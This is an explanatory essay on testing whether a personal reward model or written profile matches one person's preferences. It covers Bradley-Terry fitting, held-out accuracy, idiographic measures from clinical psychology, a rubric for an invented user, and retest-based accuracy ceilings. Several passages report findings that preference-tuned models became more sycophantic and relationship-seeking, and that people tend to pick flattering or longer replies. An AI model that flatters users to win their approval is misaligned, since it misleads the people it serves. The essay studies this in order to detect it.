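# How to validate an alignment target defined for a single individual

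## What is being validated and why one person's judgment is hard to test against

An alignment target is what an AI system ought to conform to, such as a list of rules, a company's policy or somebody's preferences. Developers of language models usually collect judgments from a large group of people, pool them, and train the system towards the replies that the group tends to prefer. But the target can also be one person's preferences and values. If an assistant drafts a woman's letters and advises her on her work, it seems reasonable to want it to follow hers, and a reply she dislikes is then a bad reply even if most people like it.

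Validating an alignment target for a single individual means checking whether a written description or model matches that person. This is hard even though the person can be asked, because her judgments are the only evidence of what is right, developers have typically built the target from the same kind of judgments, and nobody else has the standing to correct her.

### Forms of the target

*A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the target as a function r(x, y, u), a number for how well response y to prompt x satisfies user u. Nobody can observe this function, so developers approximate it. The most common approximation in research is a reward model, which scores an AI's outputs by how much people can be expected to prefer them. A general model is a reward model fit to many people's pooled judgments, with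 nothing in it specific to the user. A personal model is a reward model fit or adapted to one person's judgments.

The target can also be a text. For PRISM, a dataset of judgments by 1,500 people in 75 countries, each participant wrote a "constitution" of two to five sentences describing how an AI should behave. Another kind of target is a profile that a developer places in the model's prompt. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) builds one from a values questionnaire, labelling each value by its normalised score, from "Strongly prioritizes" (above 1.0) through "Near average" (−0.5 to 0.5) to "Much lower priority". The profile can also be a memory, which grows with use. *Tailored to you* (2026) tested this in a five-day experiment on relationship advice. One group's chatbot received summaries of all their earlier sessions, while another group's received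 the same summary of an intake questionnaire every day.

Some targets are not readable at all. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model together with a short block of numbers for each PRISM participant. They put this block, which takes up as much input as ten words, in front of that participant's prompts. A person cannot read these numbers and object to them, as she can with her constitution.

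Being able to read the target is of limited help in validating it, because a plausible set of principles can predict a person's choices without being her reasons for them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes an attempt to infer the written principles behind PRISM judgments using two different language models. The two sets of principles reproduced test judgments about equally well, at 65.7% and 66.0%, but their content differed substantially. One set favoured responses that express understanding of the user's concern, while the other dealt more with inviting elaboration and giving practical advice.

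Each of these forms can be used to predict which of two replies the person will prefer. A personal model gives the prediction directly. With a statement, profile or memory, the tester puts the text into a language model's prompt and has the model pick a reply. The same kind of test therefore applies to all of them, and it is easiest to understand with a personal model.

### Fitting a personal model and scoring it

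In an invented example, a user named Ana makes 260 pairwise judgments of an assistant's replies over ten weeks, each time choosing between two responses to the same prompt. The first 200 judgments are used to fit a personal model, and the last 60 are held out to test it. Ana also judges 50 of the pairs a second time, two weeks after she first saw them.

The standard way to get from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

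$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the model gives reply A a score of 1.2 and reply B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that Ana picks A is 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or about 69%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability, so a single score has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends evaluating a reward model by its predictions on held-out pairs and its later effects, and never reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

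To fit the model, the algorithm computes a penalty for each pair in the fitting set, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to Ana's actual choice. If she picked A in the example, the penalty is −ln 0.69, or 0.37; if she picked B, it is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make the total penalty over the 200 pairs as small as it can. This method is logistic regression on differences in score.

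Two hundred choices are far too few to teach a model what language means, so developers start from an existing model. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) use a ready-made reward model to turn each prompt and response into a list of 4,096 numbers, and learn only how to weigh them. Each user's weights are the sum of a part shared by the whole population and a personal deviation, with an added penalty to discourage large deviations. Setting the deviation to zero leaves a general model, so developers can measure what the personal part adds. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) instead fits a separate Bradley-Terry predictor to each user's comparisons alone.

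The usual measure of success is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the response the person chose a higher score than the one she rejected. Guessing gives 50%. The pairs have to be held out because a flexible model can memorise the pairs it was fitted on. Eldagla and colleagues tested an earlier personalisation method, LoRe, on a large collection of real users' judgments. It reached 99.5% on the pairs used for fitting and 61% on pairs it had not seen. Their own method scored 72.5% on the fitting pairs but 67% on the unseen ones, so it was the better model of those users.

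Accuracy gives equal weight to pairs where the model put the favoured reply's chance near 50% and pairs where it put the chance near 100%. Calibration is a finer check. If the model is well calibrated, then among the pairs where it gives the favoured reply a 70% chance, the person chooses that reply about 70% of the time. Both measures use the person's choices as the standard, which leaves open how anyone could know that her choices are sound.

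### Why other raters cannot check her answers

Most teams working with labelled data check one person's judgment by asking several people. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), which reviewed 132 publications on data quality and interviewed ten researchers, found that teams rely mainly on agreement between raters. If three raters call a picture a strawberry and one calls it a tree, somebody looks at the fourth rater's work. The paper argues that agreement is overrated even in cases like this, because raters can all misread an instruction in the same way. For judgments of preference, it notes that agreement is "not necessarily meaningful".

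The objection is stronger when the target is defined for one person. If four other people prefer the reply that the invented Ana rejected, this shows that her taste is unusual, not that she made a mistake. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from error or bad instructions, and as signal when it arises because raters must draw on their own beliefs and experience. Labelling tasks lie on a spectrum between the two, and choosing the reply one likes better is near the signal end.

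Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, model the true label of item j for person i as μ_j + δ_ij, where μ_j is the reading that people share and δ_ij is this person's stable departure from it. The label a person gives on a particular occasion can also include a momentary slip. In their illustration, two people each judge twice whether the sentence "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. One says yes both times, the other says no both times, and each stands by the answer on later review. A majority vote would treat δ_ij as error and average it away, but δ_ij is most of what one wants to know when the target is personal.

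Chew and colleagues also had data on how much the choice of standard matters. Annotators had labelled 500 items by deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Two months later, they reviewed the pooled labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. The researchers counted errors in two ways, as departures from the consensus and as answers that the annotator later rejected as incoherent. Compared with other items, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error under the consensus standard, but only 0.68 times the odds under the annotators' own later verdicts. The ninefold figure is partly a result of the method, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels itself, and judging inference between sentences is very different from expressing personal taste. Still, annotators stood by many answers that a consensus would have marked wrong.

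Other people's judgments are still a good source of first guesses about a new user. If nearly everyone finds one of her answers odd, that may be a reason to show her that pair again. But the evidence that her first answer was a slip would then be her second answer, not other people's judgments.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists and survey researchers have long had to measure things that only the respondent can report, and they distinguish reliability from validity, which the word "accuracy" tends to conflate. Reliability is how consistently a measurement repeats when nothing relevant has changed. Validity is how well it captures what it is meant to capture. Classical test theory defines reliability exactly, as the proportion of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores, with the rest due to error. Reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient.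 For example, a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

Many standard techniques assume that everyone answers the same questions. *Reliability and Validity Issues Related to Interactive Tailored Patient Assessments* (Ruland, Bakken and Røislien, 2007) describes the problem this caused for a tool that let patients pick their own symptoms from a list of 141. Patients picked ten on average, which left more than 90% of the response table empty. This ruled out Cronbach's alpha, the most popular reliability statistic, because it requires correlations between items across respondents. A user who writes her own prompts has the same problem, or a worse one, because no other respondent has seen her items.

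The same person can still be measured again, provided that the thing measured has not changed in the meantime. This is the reason for Ana's 50 repeated pairs. Such retests are rare. Harvey and her co-authors cite a count by Gavin Abercrombie and others, who found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics reported retesting the same annotators. When asked about the idea, one of Harvey's interviewees said, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

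Validity is harder to establish, and for a personal target it has two layers. The first is whether the model matches the person's judgments, which can be tested on held-out judgments. The second is whether her judgments, made quickly between two replies on a screen, match what she cares about. Kirk and colleagues give a reason to doubt the second. They brought back 530 PRISM participants to compare models blind, and the participants preferred models fine-tuned on people's preferences. Those models were also more sycophantic and showed more relationship-seeking behavior, traits the researchers suspect could do harm over a longer period. Even perfect pairwise accuracy wouldn't show that a model captures what a person wants, since she might choose the flattering reply every time without wanting flattery from an assistant.

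### Idiographic and nomothetic

Psychologists have long disputed whether one can do science on a single person, and two terms from that dispute are useful here. The German philosopher Wilhelm Windelband introduced them in a rector's address at Strasbourg in 1894. Nomothetic inquiry looks for general laws, while idiographic inquiry tries to describe one particular thing in its individual form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Windelband* explains that he meant a difference in the goal of an investigation and held that the same object could be studied in both ways.

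Robinson (2012), in *Looking Back*, traces the odd path by which the terms nomothetic and idiographic reached personality research. Hugo Münsterberg, a German psychologist at Harvard, attacked the distinction in 1899 as too divisive. His pupil Gordon Allport remembered it, and in 1937 he used nomothetic for the measurement of traits across many people and idiographic for the study of how a personality is organised within one individual. Allport hoped researchers would use both approaches, but the words became the names of two camps. When an article asked whether the science of personality was nomothetic or idiographic, Hans Eysenck replied in 1954 with a paper titled "The science of personality: Nomothetic!"

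According to *Psychology's Misuse of Statistics and Persistent Dismissal of its Critics*, William Stern insisted as early as 1911 that research on differences between people cannot substitute for research on patterns within a person. Walls, Coria and Forkus (2019), in *Citizen Health Science*, illustrate this with an example from the methodologist Ellen Hamaker. Across a population, people who type faster make fewer errors because they are better typists, but any one typist usually makes more errors when she speeds up. Advice based on the group pattern would therefore be wrong for nearly everyone in the group.

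A general reward model is nomothetic, whereas the question "does this model match Ana?" is idiographic. *Rigorous idiography* points out that idiographic data are often qualitative but need not be, and Ana's 260 choices can be counted like anyone else's. Studying individuals can also support general conclusions. Robinson describes an older tradition, going back to Wilhelm Wundt, in which researchers analysed each case separately and claimed a general law only if the same pattern appeared in every case.

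### Where the difficulty lies

One obstacle to a straightforward test is that people sometimes choose differently when they see the same pair again, and no model can be right about both answers. A model's score is therefore hard to interpret without some idea of how often the person makes the same choice twice.

One person also provides few judgments. Xie and colleagues describe sparse feedback as a persistent problem in personalisation, since a single user's interactions are often too few for a system to learn much from. Ana, the invented user, has a generous 60 held-out pairs, but changing one of her choices would still move the accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

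A typical paper also reports one score for a method, averaged over people. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) is one exception, ranking language models separately for each user from that user's own comparisons. The 67% that Eldagla and colleagues obtained is a figure for 200 users together. It could be the same if the model reached 80% for some users and performed at chance for others, so someone in Ana's position could not tell from it which group she was in.

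## Stating the claim and choosing what the person will judge

No one can test the claim "the model is aligned to Ana", because almost any result fits it. If the personal model of Ana, the invented user, predicts her choices badly, its developer can still defend the claim by saying that the model is for advice and not for letters, or that she was in an odd mood that week. Before testing, the developer has to replace the claim with a narrower one and say what result would refute it.

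### A claim that can fail

For Ana, the written claim might read:

> Ana asks the assistant for help with letters and for advice about her work. On the 60 held-out pairs from these ten weeks, the personal model will predict her quick choice between two replies more often than the general model does. The claim fails if the personal model leads by fewer than three pairs.

The claim should name the tasks, because a preference between two models can depend on them. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) studied how people informally try out models on their own work, then automated the practice for coding problems. When an AI judge took a beginner's viewpoint, one model beat another in 3% of comparisons on the original benchmark problems, 6% on rewrites with nothing personal in them, and 77% on rewrites that resembled a beginner's requests. The users were personas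 and the judge was an AI, so the size of the change may not carry over to real people. Still, it would be risky to test a claim about Ana on requests unlike the ones she makes.

The comparison model matters just as much, because if a general model also predicts 70% of Ana's choices, a personal model that predicts 70% has learned nothing useful about her in particular. The general model should also be a good one. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that personal information improved accuracy on held-out choices in the PRISM data by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a stronger general model improved it by 1.11. A developer who compares an up-to-date personal model with a weak general one could easily credit personalisation with a gain that came from the stronger underlying model.

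Three pairs out of 60 is five percentage points. Choosing that margin means judging how large an improvement would be worth having, which is separate from whether a lead of that size could be luck. The choice can decide the verdict. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had 94 American adults judge a chatbot's replies to people in distress, some written in the style of a friend and others in the style of a therapist. They announced beforehand that they would call the two styles equally helpful if the average ratings differed by less than half a point on a scale from 0 to 4. The difference was 0.10, with a 90% interval from −0.08 to 0.27, so the styles met that criterion. When participants rated how desirable the replies were, the styles were equivalent within 0.5 points but not within 0.4, so anyone who chose the margin after seeing those data could have reported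 either result.

Before fitting any model of the ratings, Chen and her co-authors wrote a time-stamped plan that set out the sample, the definitions and the main tests, although they did not register it publicly. Their main prediction was that people who call an attribute important would give more weight to a matching feature of the text. The average effect was 0.09 rating points (95% interval −0.08 to 0.25), and they reported the prediction as unsupported. A related test with a different choice of text features gave a significant result (p = 0.02), and without a plan it would have been tempting to lead with that. They also disclosed that they had already looked at the link between ratings and length, so they did not present it as a discovery. Ana's developer should likewise disclose anything learned from the 200 fitting pairs and not present it as a discovery.

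### What counts as her judgment

Ana's claim is about quick choices, but several other kinds of judgment could serve as the ground truth. The claim has to specify which one it uses, because ratings, rankings, bids and behaviour often favour different models, as Kirk and colleagues found.

| Kind of judgment | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Quick choice between two replies | Her immediate preference, in the form that the personal model predicts | She has not yet used either reply, and length or flattery can sway her |
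| Rating of a single reply | How good she finds it, even when both replies in a pair are poor | Her use of the scale can drift from week to week |
| Ranking of several replies | An order among more than two replies | She has to separate replies she likes equally, and the size of the gaps is lost |
| Choice after reflection | Her preference once she has reread the replies and checked the facts | She may settle on whichever choice is easier to defend |
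| Later satisfaction | Whether the reply served her when she used it | Luck and memory intrude, and she never finds out how the rejected reply would have done |
| Observed behaviour | What she does with a reply, such as sending, editing or ignoring it | One act can have opposite causes: a long exchange may mean interest or repeated corrections |
| Text she wrote | What she wants in general, in her own terms | Her words may be too abstract to settle a choice between two actual replies |

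Quick choices are easy to collect by the hundred, which is why most of this research depends on them. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, each additional 100 characters in an opening reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds that the participant would pick it. An AI grader also scored replies from 1 to 10 for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and unwarranted flattery. After adjusting for length and three other traits, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher on the participants' 100-point preference scale. The association was about twice as large for specific, tailored content, at 4.88 points, so participants were hardly rewarding flattery alone. These are correlations, but they make it likely that the more flattering of two equally useful replies will tend to win.

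Asking people directly whether a reply merely agrees with them only partly solves the problem. Chi and colleagues asked raters specific questions about endorsement, such as whether the reply accepted the writer's explanation of events or her moral judgment of somebody else. By majority vote, the raters spotted 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained annotators had both marked. Ana might do better or worse, because she would be reading about her own quarrel, whereas the raters were reading replies to strangers' posts. The two trained annotators also agreed only moderately with each other about endorsement (a kappa of 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

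There is little evidence on whether using choices made after reflection, or later satisfaction, protects against flattery, though one would expect the effect of flattery to wear off. Kirk and colleagues collected all their judgments in sessions averaging 52 minutes, so we cannot tell from their data which replies people would still have chosen a week later. A tester who wants reflective choices should fix in advance how long the person waits and what she may look up. The tester should also not treat the person's reasons as more authoritative than her choices, since people sometimes defend a choice they never made, an effect known as choice blindness.

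Written statements have the advantage of staying accurate over time. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants the preferences they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that the text still described them. Whether such statements predict anything depends on how concrete they are. Before chatting with any model, PRISM participants rated the importance of seven attributes, including creativity and factuality. Chen and colleagues found that people who rated an attribute as relatively important gave higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on it. But the same people did not reliably favour replies that scored higher on a text feature meant to represent the attribute, such as varied vocabulary for creativity. The statements therefore seem to reflect real preferences, though a developer could not easily turn them into a rule for scoring replies.

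Length was the feature most strongly linked to ratings, although the survey had never asked about it. A reply one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation got 5.56 more points out of 100. Participants' priorities among the seven attributes did not predict how much length mattered to them, but their plain requests did. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. However, the automatic rules that searched the feedback for such requests found only about a fifth of them. The models in PRISM also had instructions to stay under 50 words, so a preference for longer replies there is weak evidence about letters that run to a page. For Ana, "keep it under ten lines" is probably a more useful statement than "I value concision".

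Her quick choices are still a sensible main measure, because they are what the personal model predicts and she has made 260 of them. They need a second measure alongside them that is harder to sway and is based on concrete things she wants.

### Measures built from one person's concerns

Clinical psychologists faced a similar problem in measuring distress. Monte Shapiro, who headed the psychology service at the Maudsley Hospital in London, believed that the long standard questionnaires of his day missed patients' own complaints (Latchford, 2019). In 1961 he published the Personal Questionnaire, whose items come from a conversation with the patient. *Psychological assessment and 'the lost clinicians'* (Chalkley, 2020) reproduces one that a young mother helped to construct. One of its ten items, "Feeling of being dirty when I fetch my daughter from the nursery", would not appear on any general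 anxiety scale.

In Shapiro's original version, the patient compared pairs of statements describing the same problem at different levels of severity. If her answers contradicted each other, the clinician could see immediately that the measurement was unreliable. The procedure was cumbersome, and later versions simplified it. Mulhall (1977), in *Systematic self-assessment by P.Q.R.S.T*, replaced the custom-made statements with a fixed set of adjectives that can qualify any symptom, and kept consistency within a single sitting as the measure of reliability. This measure is attractive for work on one individual because it requires no other respondents.

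Elliott, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Psychometrics of the Personal Questionnaire*, describe the version most common today:

1. The client writes down, in her own words, the problems she wants help with.
2. An interviewer copies each problem onto a card and asks about five areas she may have left out: symptoms, mood, specific performance, relationships and self-esteem.
3. Together they split compound statements, clarify vague ones and discard duplicates, until about ten remain.
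4. The client ranks the cards by importance.
5. She rates how much each problem bothered her over the past seven days, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (maximum possible), and repeats the rating before each session.

Building the list takes about half an hour, and each later rating takes less than a minute. Scores from two occasions before therapy showed a moderate correlation of 0.57 across five data sets from three countries.

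Chalkley argues that psychologists have misunderstood the personal questionnaire by concentrating on its scales. He sees it mainly as a way of sampling a person's concerns, and thinks measurement can come later. This seems right for alignment targets too, because a precise scale is of little use if the list of concerns omits what most often makes Ana reject a reply.

Goal attainment scaling, which Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman introduced in 1968, puts more of the work into the scale. For each goal, the person and a clinician write five possible outcomes before treatment begins. The expected outcome gets 0, two better ones get +1 and +2, and two worse ones get −1 and −2. On an agreed date, a rater picks the description that best matches what happened. A formula then combines the goals into one score:

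$$T = 50 + \frac{10 \sum w_i x_i}{\sqrt{(1-\rho)\sum w_i^2 + \rho\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}}$$

Here x_i is the score on goal i, w_i is its weight, and ρ is the assumed correlation between goals, usually 0.3. If every goal turns out as expected, T is 50. With three equally weighted goals scored +1, 0 and +1, the sum in the numerator is 2, the square root is √4.8, or about 2.19, and T is about 59. People who expect little will score well, which is the obvious weakness of this measure.

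Elliott and colleagues write that it lacks psychometric research despite its wide use, but *Idiographic Goal Measures for Psychotherapy* cites emerging evidence for the reliability and validity of goal-focused measures, including this one.

The Goal-Based Outcome tool is much simpler. A person writes up to three goals in a free-text box and rates progress on each from 0 (not met at all) to 10 (fully met). English mental health services for young people use it widely. Duncan, Cooper and Saxon (2022) examined it in *Test–retest stability, convergent validity, and sensitivity to change*, using data from a randomised trial of 329 pupils aged 13 to 16 with moderate to severe emotional symptoms in 18 London schools. The trial randomly assigned 167 pupils to up to ten sessions of counselling plus their school's usual pastoral care, and 162 to pastoral care alone. Each pupil set goals at the start,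 with an assessor present rather than the counsellor, and rated the same goals again after 6, 12 and 24 weeks.

The correlation between ratings was 0.40 from the start to week 6, 0.62 from week 6 to week 12, and 0.27 from the start to week 24. These figures don't measure reliability alone, because half the pupils were having counselling meant to change what they were rating. If some improved faster than others, the correlation would fall even with a perfect instrument. A standard self-esteem questionnaire had a higher correlation, 0.72, over the same first six weeks, but averaging its ten items removes some of the noise found in a single rating. Duncan and colleagues say that a gap of one or two weeks would suit a retest better.

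The tool was sensitive to change. Duncan and colleagues counted a pupil as reliably improved if any goal rose by three or more points and none fell by that much. By this rule, 81% of the counselled pupils improved, compared with 47.5% of the others. On a standard distress questionnaire, the figures were 31.7% and 21.7%. Some of the extra sensitivity probably comes from asking pupils about what they personally wanted to change. But the rule also makes it easier to count as improved, since a pupil with three goals has three chances. The pupils also knew whether they were getting counselling. Both problems can arise with a rubric for an AI assistant.

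### A five-item rubric for Ana

Of the three methods, the Personal Questionnaire is the easiest to adapt. The Goal-Based Outcome tool covers at most three goals and tracks progress over weeks, but Ana judges single replies. Goal attainment scaling would require writing 25 descriptions for five items.

Ana starts by writing down what she wants from a reply and what has made her reject one. The five areas in the clinical interview don't apply, so the interviewer needs other prompts. The survey by Itzhak and colleagues is a reasonable source. Of 51 mostly technical volunteers, 92% said that they judge a model's output by correctness, 59% by clarity and 41% by its fit with their way of working. Tone and trustworthiness also came up often when the researchers analysed published comparisons of models. These are only reminders, and Ana is free to say that she doesn't care about one of them. If she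 writes "short and honest", that becomes two cards. Suppose that these five remain, in her order of importance:

1. "It tells me if there's a hole in my plan."
2. "I could send this letter after changing a few words."
3. "It says when it isn't sure of a fact."
4. "The answer comes in the first two sentences."
5. "It sounds like me and not like a brochure."

She rates each reply on each item from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), or marks the item as not applicable. She needs that last option because items 2 and 5 make sense only for letters. PRISM's feedback form also had a not-applicable option, and in open-ended conversations participants used it for about a fifth of the ratings on how well a reply reflected their values.

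Item 1 is meant to catch sycophancy, and Ana is most likely to get this item wrong, given how much endorsement the raters in Chi's study missed. So she should have to mark the sentence where the reply disagrees with her. If her plan has a flaw and she can't find such a sentence, the reply gets a 1, even if it felt frank.

Ruland and colleagues distinguish scales, whose items all reflect one underlying quality, from indexes, whose items together define what the tester is measuring. Ana's rubric is an index, so its items need not correlate. A reply can be both candid and long-winded, for example, so a low correlation between items 1 and 4 would not be a defect. Dropping an item because it doesn't correlate with the others would change what the rubric measures. The better check is for Ana to use the rubric on a few replies from the fitting set and say whether anything she cares about is missing.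 After that, the wording stays fixed.

Ana can rate only the held-out pairs on which the two models favour different replies, without knowing which model favours which. The other pairs can't separate the models, so most of the effort of rating both replies in all 60 pairs, which could take up to 600 ratings, would be wasted. The developer then averages the applicable items and compares the replies that the personal model favoured with those that the general model favoured. The written plan should include this comparison and say how its result will be used. Because the main claim is about quick choices, a good rubric result should not change the verdict if that claim fails. If the claim passes but the rubric result is bad, that would suggest that the personal model has learned what appeals to Ana at a glance more than what she says she wants.

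### Can anyone compare personal measures?

The standard objection to such instruments, which Duncan and colleagues report, is that the scores can't be compared across people. A 6 from Ana for "sounds like me" and a 6 from another user for "cites its sources" measure different things. Another drawback, which Chalkley notes, is that idiographic assessment is much slower than the standard kind. Chalkley also notes that personal questionnaires never came into wide use.

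The objection about comparison matters little for the claim about Ana, because she scores the replies favoured by both models on the same items. The result is a difference between those models for her, and it doesn't depend on anyone else's scores. The objection does apply if a company wants to know whether Ana is better served than other users, or averages rubric scores over its customers to choose a training method. Even then, the company could count the users for whom the personal model beat the general one on their own rubrics, much as Duncan and colleagues counted pupils who improved on their own goals.

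A more serious worry is that a single person may write a rubric that is too easy. If one of Ana's items were "it is polite", nearly every reply would get a 7 and the personal model would look excellent. Rating the general model's favoured replies on the same items reveals the problem, because an item on which both models always do well adds nothing to the difference between their scores. Ana can keep the politeness item if it matters to her, but it isn't evidence that the personal model fits her preferences better than the general model does.

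## Measuring how consistently the person judges

If a personal model predicts 80% of someone's held-out choices, the other 20% could be due to flaws in the model or to her own inconsistency. To find out, a tester shows her some of the pairs again. The share on which she makes the same choice both times is her retest agreement. It sets limits on the accuracy ceiling, the highest accuracy one could expect of any model given how inconsistently she answers.

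### Running a retest

Ana, the invented user, judges 50 of her pairs a second time. The tester should draw them at random from the kind of pairs used in the held-out test, because people are more consistent on easy pairs than on hard ones. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single annotator corrected the grammatical analysis of medieval Latin documents, then compared decisions on phrases that had recurred weeks or months later. The part-of-speech labels matched 99.3% of the time. The paper treats its consistency figures as an upper bound for the whole collection, because phrases that recur in such documents are formulaic and easier to label consistently. A retest using only Ana's most clear-cut pairs would similarly overestimate her consistency.

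The replies have to be the stored ones, word for word. If the assistant writes new replies to the same prompt, Ana is judging a new pair, so a different choice doesn't show that she is inconsistent.

The retest should also use the same kind of judgment that the claim is about. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled the causal function of each, then did the same again months later. In all three myths, the reader divided the text in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. So a person can be reliable at one judgment and unreliable at a closely related one. Ana's agreement with her own earlier quick choices is no evidence of how consistent her 1-to-7 rubric ratings are, so those ratings need a small retest of their own.

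The wait before repeating a question is a compromise. *Test–retest stability of patient experience items* explains that people may recall their answers after a short gap, while what is being measured may change over a long one. *Prediction of depression in European general practice attendees* reports that experts recommend anything from an hour to a year, depending on the task, and that two to 14 days is usual. The study used two weeks, on the reasoning that patients would have forgotten their answers but kept their opinions. Two weeks is more a rule of thumb than a finding, but it is a sensible default, and Ana's pairs are also repeated after two weeks.

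Other judgments should separate the two showings of a pair, and the screen should neither mark the pair as a repeat nor show the earlier choice. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, had students choose between the same gambles many times, with at least 107 other choices between repeats in their second study. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, used a gap of at least 12 items when eight annotators rated how similar two AI responses were. Each annotator saw three pairs again with the sides reversed. Of the 24 repeated ratings, 16 matched exactly for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and none moved by more than one point on the five-point scale. For rubric ratings like Ana's, near matches are therefore worth reporting as well as exact ones.

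If the replies stay on the same sides when pairs are repeated, someone who clicks on the left whenever she is unsure will look perfectly consistent on the pairs she is unsure about. Qiu and colleagues reversed every pair, which overcorrects because each of those left clicks then counts as a changed answer. To estimate a ceiling, it is better to decide at random whether to swap each pair. The measured agreement is then right on average for a held-out test that also randomizes the sides. If Ana agreed with herself much more often on the unswapped pairs, that would reveal a habit of favoring one side.

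There also has to be a rule for ties. If Ana is allowed to answer "about the same", she might prefer reply A the first time she sees a pair and call the two replies about the same the second time. This is neither a repeat nor a reversal, and the usual formulas for the ceiling assume only two possible answers. The simplest remedy is to make her choose every time and let her mark a choice as close. Forcing her to choose between replies she likes equally will produce some reversals, but it has the same effect in the held-out test, so the ceiling still applies.

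### How remembered answers inflate agreement

A retest is informative only if the second answer is a fresh judgment. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, note that critics doubt that it is, because respondents may remember what they said. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) explain that people influenced by their earlier answers can look more consistent than they are, so researchers overestimate reliability and underestimate change.

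The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. If a person remembers her first answer on a share m of the pairs and just repeats it, while answering the rest afresh with true agreement A, the observed agreement is

$$A_{\text{observed}} = m + (1 - m)A$$

Ana repeats 41 of her 50 choices, which is 82%. Suppose she answered 10 of the pairs from memory, so they would have matched whatever she thought of the replies. On the other 40 she made the same choice 31 times, so her agreement on fresh judgments would be 77.5%. If her developer used 82%, they would set the ceiling too high and count some of Ana's inconsistency as model error.

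However, Ana may remember a choice without being swayed by it. She may remember best the pairs she felt strongly about, and she might have made the same choice on those anyway. Dropping every remembered pair would then make her look less consistent than she is. After the last repeat, a tester can ask her which pairs she recognised and what she recalls choosing, and report agreement with and without those pairs. Asking earlier would prompt her to look for repeats.

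Waiting longer also helps. In *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, Rettig and Struminskaya found that most respondents couldn't recall their answers after four months. But a pair of full replies to one's own request may be easier to recognise than a survey question.

### Deriving the accuracy ceiling

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) uses the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any predictor could reach, to derive a ceiling on how predictable emotion labels are. The labels are uncertain there because the annotator is picked at random from a group. A personal target has only one annotator, so the uncertainty comes from how her answers vary between occasions.

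Suppose Ana has a usual choice for every pair, and on any occasion she departs from it with probability e, which is less than one half and the same for all pairs. Her two answers match if she gives the usual choice both times or departs from it both times:

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

Multiplying this by 2 and subtracting 1 gives 2A − 1 = (1 − 2e)², so 1 − 2e is the square root of 2A − 1. The best possible model always predicts her usual choice, and it is right whenever she makes that choice, with probability 1 − e. The ceiling C is therefore

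$$C = 1 - e = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

For Ana, A is 0.82, so 2A − 1 is 0.64 and its square root is 0.8. Her ceiling is 90%, and she departs from her usual choice one time in ten. The ceiling is higher than her retest agreement because retest agreement compares two answers, either of which may be an error, whereas a perfect model's prediction is compared with only one. Birnbaum and Bahra use the same arithmetic to estimate one person's error rate from her reversals. In their example, a person who reverses 32% of repeated choices has an error rate of 20%.

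Ana could also reach 82% if she had a firm preference on 32 of the 50 pairs, which she always repeated, and chose at random on the other 18. She would then match herself on all 32 firm pairs and about 9 of the others, for a total of about 41. A perfect model would also match her on the 32 firm pairs and about half of the other 18, so in this case the ceiling equals the retest agreement, 82%.

No other mixture of firm and shaky pairs can take the ceiling outside these two values. To see why, let each pair i have its own probability e_i of an unusual answer, between 0 and one half, and write d_i for 1 − 2e_i. This number is 1 for a perfectly firm pair and 0 for a toss-up. The average of d_i is 2C − 1, and the average of d_i² is 2A − 1. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so C is at least A. And since the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares,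 C is at most the value given by the formula:

$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

The upper limit is a version of Thomas Cover and Peter Hart's 1967 result about nearest-neighbour classification, in which a program copies the label of the most similar case it knows. With enough data, the copied label and the true one behave like two independent answers to the same question. In *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, Devroye (1981) proved that their inequality holds for every distribution of the data.

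Ana's ceiling is therefore between 82% and 90%, before allowing for the small number of repeats. The 95% interval for her retest agreement runs from about 69% to 90%, and applying the inequality to both ends gives ceilings from 69% to 95%. From a retest of 50 pairs, her developer can conclude that 99% accuracy is unattainable, but can't tell whether a model at 80% has room to improve.

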